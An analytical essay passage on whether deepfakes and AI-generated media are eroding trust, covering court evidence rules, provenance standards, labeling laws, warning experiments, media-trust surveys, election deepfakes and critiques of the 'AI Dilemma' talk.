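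*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on the International Criminal Court, points out that a claim of fakery can give the person making it a procedural advantage even if it doesn't persuade the judges. Prosecutors may have to find whoever filmed an atrocity, or pay for an expert, before they can rely on the footage. CU Boulder quotes a researcher who fears that if such claims continue, jurors will give authentic footage little or no weight.

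Courts also face the opposite problem of forged exhibits. In February 2026, the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports American state courts, published an article on both problems, *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, by Heaton, Cleary and Navin. It describes *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California case in which plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a deepfake video of a witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness's face barely moved and that her mannerisms seemed to repeat. Much better fakes can now be made with a cheap subscription. In Florida, a woman spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her, and prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges. The article reports no confirmed case of a lawyer knowingly submitting AI-generated evidence.

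Heaton and colleagues argue that courts depend on a public belief that they decide cases on the facts. A court that relied on a forgery, or wrongly threw out a genuine recording, would weaken this belief. Their argument is plausible, but so far the evidence shows more worry than lost trust. In a poll described in Court News Ohio's *State Courts Top List of Trusted Government Institutions, Poll Finds*, 51% of respondents thought AI would do courts more harm than good, and 31% thought it would help. Respondents were considering AI's effects on courts in general, not forged exhibits.

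American law makes it easy to get a recording before a jury. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party only has to offer enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the item genuine. A witness who knows a person's voice can identify it on a recording, even though good clones fool most listeners. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarizes a forthcoming article arguing that the rules assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for authentication to work.

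The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a Rule 901(c) that addresses both forgeries and baseless denials. A party who calls an item a deepfake would first have to offer enough evidence to support a finding that it is fake, so merely saying "that could be AI" would not be enough. The party relying on the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. But a poor defendant facing a real forgery might not be able to afford the expert needed to challenge it.

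The committee also considered Rule 707, which would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that no expert presents. Heaton and colleagues welcome the proposal, but it covers output that a party openly presents as machine-generated. It would not have applied to the *Mendones* video, which the plaintiffs passed off as real testimony.

On May 7, 2026, the committee declined to advance either rule, according to Mondaq. The American Bar Association had called Rule 707 redundant, Lexvisio (2026) reports, and the committee scheduled a conference with technical experts for October 15. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee had been holding Rule 901(c) in reserve since 2025 to act quickly if problems arose. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward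 mothballing" the whole project. Ontario has gone further and is drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

The committee's caution has some basis. Testimony in a U.S. Courts (2026) hearing packet cites a November 2025 memorandum that found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered as evidence. Starling Lab (2026), a research center on digital records, still calls courtroom deepfakes a theoretical threat. But a search of published cases would miss any forgery that nobody noticed, and many that never led to a written ruling. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the truth came out only when a court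 sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The court record of the dropped case contains no ruling on whether the recordings were authentic, and nobody has established that the informant used AI.

### How provenance works and where it fails

The leading technical standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies.

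When someone takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. It stores the hash with details such as the time and the device, and signs this record with a private key. If the photographer crops the picture, compatible editing software adds a signed record of the crop and links it to the earlier one. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the stored one, and checks that the signatures come from trusted issuers. If someone has changed the picture without recording the change, the hashes don't match.

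A valid record shows who or what signed the file, but not that the scene was real. A forger can point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake. The camera can also have flaws. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not captured.

Provenance records are also easy to lose. Screenshots don't include them, and many platforms delete them when they process an upload. When *The Washington Post* posted an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real. Chesney and Citron warned in 2019 that provenance systems would be of limited use until one became ubiquitous and the main platforms adopted it, or even required it for posting.

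Wide adoption of cameras that sign recordings would hurt people whose genuine recordings are unsigned. In the earlier example, there are 100 genuine recordings and 25 fakes, and listeners are 80% sure that the politician made the remark. If cameras sign 90 of the genuine recordings and none of the fakes, listeners can be certain that a signed recording is genuine. But only 10 of the 35 unsigned recordings are genuine, so listeners who hear an unsigned one are 29% sure. If cameras sign only 10 of the genuine recordings, listeners who hear an unsigned one are still 78% sure.

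A bystander who films the police on an old phone could lose credibility as phones that record provenance data become more common. So could an activist who removes that data to protect a source. Starling Lab describes a courtroom version, the "Reverse CSI Effect", in which lawyers encourage jurors who have heard of provenance to distrust genuine images that lack it.

### Labeling duties

Most labeling laws apply to AI output, not to genuine recordings. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Organizations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for obvious art, satire and fiction. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already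 on the market more time to add the marks.

China has required both visible labels and hidden marks on AI output since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act also covers hidden marks in AI output, and a 2025 amendment extends it to genuine recordings. From 2027, the amendment requires large platforms to show users any available provenance data, and from 2028 it requires makers of new cameras and phones to offer a way to embed that data.

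Criminals can ignore these duties by running a freely available model that adds no marks. The marks also do little to protect a genuine recording, because a politician can say that a forger removed them. Even a label that viewers believe may not undo the effect of a fake. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), a deepfake still influenced participants who believed a warning that it was fake.

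## Whether fakes have lowered trust, and the case against the word "collapse"

A viewer who dismisses one genuine video as fake may still believe the next. Distrust becomes general only if fakes, or news about fakes, lead people to doubt things unrelated to the fakes. Researchers have looked for this effect in experiments, and pollsters have asked Americans since the 1970s how much they trust the news.

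### From one fake to general doubt

In 2020, the political communication researchers Vaccari and Chadwick published an early experiment using a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump an insulting name. BuzzFeed had made the video with the comedian Jordan Peele as a warning about deepfakes, and partway through, Peele appears beside Obama, doing his voice. The researchers randomly assigned 2,005 British adults to watch a four-second clip of the insult, a 26-second clip that also didn't show Peele, or the full video. They then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

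The shortened clips did not fool more people than the full video. About 15% of those who saw the shortest clip thought Obama had said it, compared with 16% for the longer clip and 17% for the full video. But more people were unsure after seeing the shortened clips (35% and 37%) than after seeing the full video (28%). Unsure participants also trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier trust in it.

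The deepfake itself had a tiny effect on trust. The shortened clips made about 8.5 more people in every hundred unsure. Multiplying that share by the 0.175-point loss in trust associated with being unsure gives an average loss of 0.015 points. The researchers found no other effect on trust. They had no comparison group that watched no video, so the full video may have reassured people as much as the clips unsettled them.

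*The Washington Post* ran the pair's summary of the study under a headline about such videos eroding "trust in all news media", although the study's questions covered only social media. Chadwick (2020), in *New article*, complained that editors had changed the headline without asking and that it somewhat misrepresented the findings. In the summary, the pair warned of a spiral in which fakes create uncertainty, which leads to distrust and then cynicism, and cynical people share things more carelessly. The experiment weakly supports the first two steps, for a few minutes after a single clip, and did not test the others.

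Other experiments have measured the harm to the person in the fake. Two with 5,724 Americans in fall 2020 found that deepfakes hurt their targets about as much as other fake news or ordinary attack ads did, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. PsyPost describes newer experiments that followed participants in the United States and the Netherlands over three waves and found that deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realized the videos were fake. But a lower opinion of one politician is very different from distrust of video or news in general.

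### What warnings do

People may hear about deepfakes much more often than they see them. Only 4% of Vaccari and Chadwick's participants remembered seeing the Obama video before, although it had gone viral. Warnings about deepfakes could therefore make more people doubtful than the deepfakes do.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested the effects of warning people about deepfakes in two online experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 participants watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Above the video, some participants saw a warning that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how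 strongly they agreed that the video was fake.

The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points, as a useful warning should, but it also raised suspicion of the real video by 0.73 points. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. Its 1,925 participants all knew his party, so the clip would have surprised many of them. The warning increased the share who called the clip a deepfake from 24% to 35%. The share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion fell by 14 percentage points, so the warning left some participants with a false belief about his record.

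The warning appeared directly above the video, so viewers might reasonably have taken it as a hint about that video. People who hear about deepfakes on the news and see a politician's speech a week later get no such hint. Ternovski and colleagues also caution that they tested only alarming language. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and an interactive game both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. Better teaching may avoid some of the damage, if people who catch more fakes don't also reject more real videos.

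*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that tracked both what readers said and what they did. Some readers were shown how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations, and their trust in the *Süddeutsche* also fell. Yet their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5% in the short term, and five months later subscriber retention was 1.1% higher. When readers can't check a picture themselves, a newspaper that checks pictures for them becomes more valuable, even if they trust it a little less. However, these people already read a serious newspaper, and someone without a source like that has no obvious place to find pictures that have been checked.

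### Trust surveys before and after generative AI

Gallup asks Americans how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". The table shows the share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

| Year | Trust in the media |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 68–72% |
| 1997 | 53% |
| 2016 | 32% |
| 2020 | 40% |
| 2023 | 32% |
| 2024 | 31% |
| 2025 | 28% |
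| 2026 | 33% |

The figures up to 2025 come from Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* and *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*. Trust in the media had already fallen to 32% in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and in 2026 it was one point higher. Generative AI may have contributed to the four points lost between 2023 and 2025, but it can't have caused the much larger fall before then.

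*U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the latest rise in trust mainly to Republicans. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that trust is now 22% among Republicans and 50% among Democrats, whose trust peaked at 76% in 2018. Synthetic media did not become rarer or less convincing in 2026, so if they lowered trust, something else raised it by more.

Other surveys from 2026 conflict on whether trust in news rose or fell. *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that trust in national and local news rose across parties and age groups, while trust in social media hardly changed. But *Public Confidence in TV News and Newspapers at Record Lows, Gallup Finds* (Bannister, 2026) reports record lows for both in Gallup's June poll on confidence in institutions. Gallup's figures count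 only people with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence, and a small change in wording can affect survey results more than a year of events.

International figures best fit the talk's prediction. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets in 2026. Trust in news fell in 29 of them, and the overall figure was 37%, the lowest the institute has recorded, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. The figure was 40% in each of the institute's previous three reports, so trust was flat for the first years of generative AI and then fell three points. The Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru had the sharpest falls, but AI tools are also available in many countries where trust held up.

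None of these surveys can isolate the effect of fakes, because no comparable population has lived through the same years without them. Comparing people who see many fakes with people who see few would not solve the problem, because heavy users of social media see more fakes and may have trusted newspapers less to begin with. The questions are also about news organizations. A woman who no longer believes videos from strangers may trust her local paper more as a result, and her answers about the press would not show whether she still believes her son's voice on the phone.

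### The "last human election"

Harris had worried that "information bots" would flood the 2024 campaign, while Raskin expected computing power to decide later elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world.

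Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making the same content without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert, would never have cost more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", such as a slowed-down video of Kamala Harris that made her seem to slur her words, were seven times as common in the American campaign as AI-generated content.

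The database can include only fakes that somebody noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have many gaps. Their cost estimates also apply better to a single fake than to thousands. A voice actor could have recorded the fake Biden call in New Hampshire for a modest fee, but could not have held a different conversation with each voter. Even so, nobody found the flood of fakes Harris feared. PolitiFact notes that the Biden call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. It quotes Schneier's view that AI did not drive two of the main false stories late in the campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes did seem to stir up partisan hostility, which they can do without fooling anyone.

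In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. This was about as direct an attack on an election as a deepfake can make, yet she won with 63% of the vote. A similar fake could still matter in a close contest.

In April, ahead of the 2026 midterms, The American Prospect (2026) described American politics as inundated with deepfakes. More than two dozen states had passed laws on political deepfakes during election season, most of which require only that campaigns disclose their use of AI. This looks more like Harris's flood than 2024 did. But the number of fakes can't test Raskin's prediction, which depends on whether AI-run persuasion changed enough votes to decide a race.

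### Supply, demand and persuasion

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, because the supply of falsehoods never limited their spread. Anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they could read. A small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions consumes most of them, while most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets. Forgers still have to find an audience, because cheaper production does not increase demand for false stories or the time people have to read them.

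They apply the same reasoning to quality. Reliable content is so much more common than misleading content that, to tip the balance, AI would have to increase the appeal of falsehoods 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news. They also think people can dismiss real evidence as fake without the technology, since Trump questioned the *Access Hollywood* tape years before good deepfakes existed. They admit that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media. *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), a later review, concludes that the effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not occur.

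This is a strong argument against the idea that AI will make most people believe false things. It is weaker against trust collapse, because people can lose trust without consuming any misinformation. To mistake the real Netanyahu video for a fake, people didn't have to want misinformation, only to know that fakes were everywhere. The argument also doesn't apply to voice scams, since a scammer needs to deceive only one person and can reach her by phone. Kapoor and Narayanan treat scams as a separate problem for much the same reason.

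The argument is also weaker on persuasion by chatbots. In 2023, Simon and colleagues left out the idea that AI would form relationships with people to mislead them, which was the core of Raskin's prediction, because they considered it "entirely speculative". In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring messages to the individual added little, as Simon and colleagues had expected. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and a campaign would still have to get voters to start a conversation and keep it going. But the effect on people who are reached now looks more worrying than it did in 2023.

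Simon and colleagues also warn that excessive alarm can reduce trust in accurate news, and Ternovski's experiments and the German field study support them. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content, so the alarm has reached the public. Harris and Raskin were among those raising it. They told their audience that content-based verification "just does not work", which is a much stronger warning than the one Ternovski's participants read, but nobody has measured its effect on viewers' trust.

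### The critics and the speakers' answers

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, made the fullest case against the talk in her Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She calls the talk a moral panic that recycles the methods of *The Social Dilemma*. She says it gives AI godlike powers and treats technology as the proven cause of harms that have many causes. The second charge applies to trust. Harris has repeatedly blamed social media for the loss of shared reality, but Gallup's figure for trust in the mass media had already fallen from about 70% to 53% by 1997, before any of the major platforms existed.

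Weiss-Blatt also objects to a survey that the speakers mentioned three times. They said that half of more than 700 leading researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The survey had 738 respondents, but only 162 answered the question about losing control of AI, and 81 of those put the chance at 10% or more. "Half" is right only for the people who answered that question, who were less than a quarter of the number the speakers gave. Only 17% of the researchers contacted had responded to the survey, and those most worried about AI may have been the most willing to reply. The error was serious because the speakers were asking for the public's trust, but it has no bearing on voice cloning or deepfakes. Weiss-Blatt considers deepfakes a real problem and had warned in November 2022 that people could easily weaponize the technology.

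Steven Levy covered the New York version of the talk for WIRED in a column titled *How to Start an AI Panic* (2023). The radio host and lawyer Hugh Hewitt was more sympathetic. In the interview *Technologist Tristan Harris On "The Social Dilemma"* (2023), he told Harris that he found the dangers convincing but wanted an annotated version of the talk "so that we can check your work", because mistakes in regulation have enormous consequences. He had been unable to confirm the speakers' statement that several Manhattan Project scientists had killed themselves. Harris replied that he did not know whether they had been Manhattan Project scientists, but believed there were documented suicides among people worried about nuclear weapons. The center's notes to the video give sources for only some of the talk's claims.

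Harris and Raskin answered some objections in the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (May 2023). To people who thought AI's benefits would outweigh its harms, they replied that a dysfunctional society might not be able to use the benefits. To those who feared losing to China, they said that reckless American releases were helping China catch up. They also rejected the idea that bad actors are the main danger and blamed ordinary commercial use. This fits the talk's emphasis on the race between companies better than its examples on trust, which mostly feature bad actors. None of the five answers addresses whether trust was falling.

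In his later defense, the 2026 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris rejects the idea that nobody can know where a technology will lead. He argues that anyone who understands the incentives can foresee at least the general direction of the outcome, as he believes he did with social media. Incentives explain why companies released voice cloning tools so quickly and why criminals use them. But they are little help in predicting how far trust will fall, or how soon banks, newspapers and families will find other ways to check, because banks and newspapers have incentives too.

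Weiss-Blatt's last charge is that sensational talk about extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, and in every case present harms worried them more. The charge therefore looks wrong for the general public. The experiments did not cover legislators or newsrooms, which have to divide limited time and money between the two kinds of risk.
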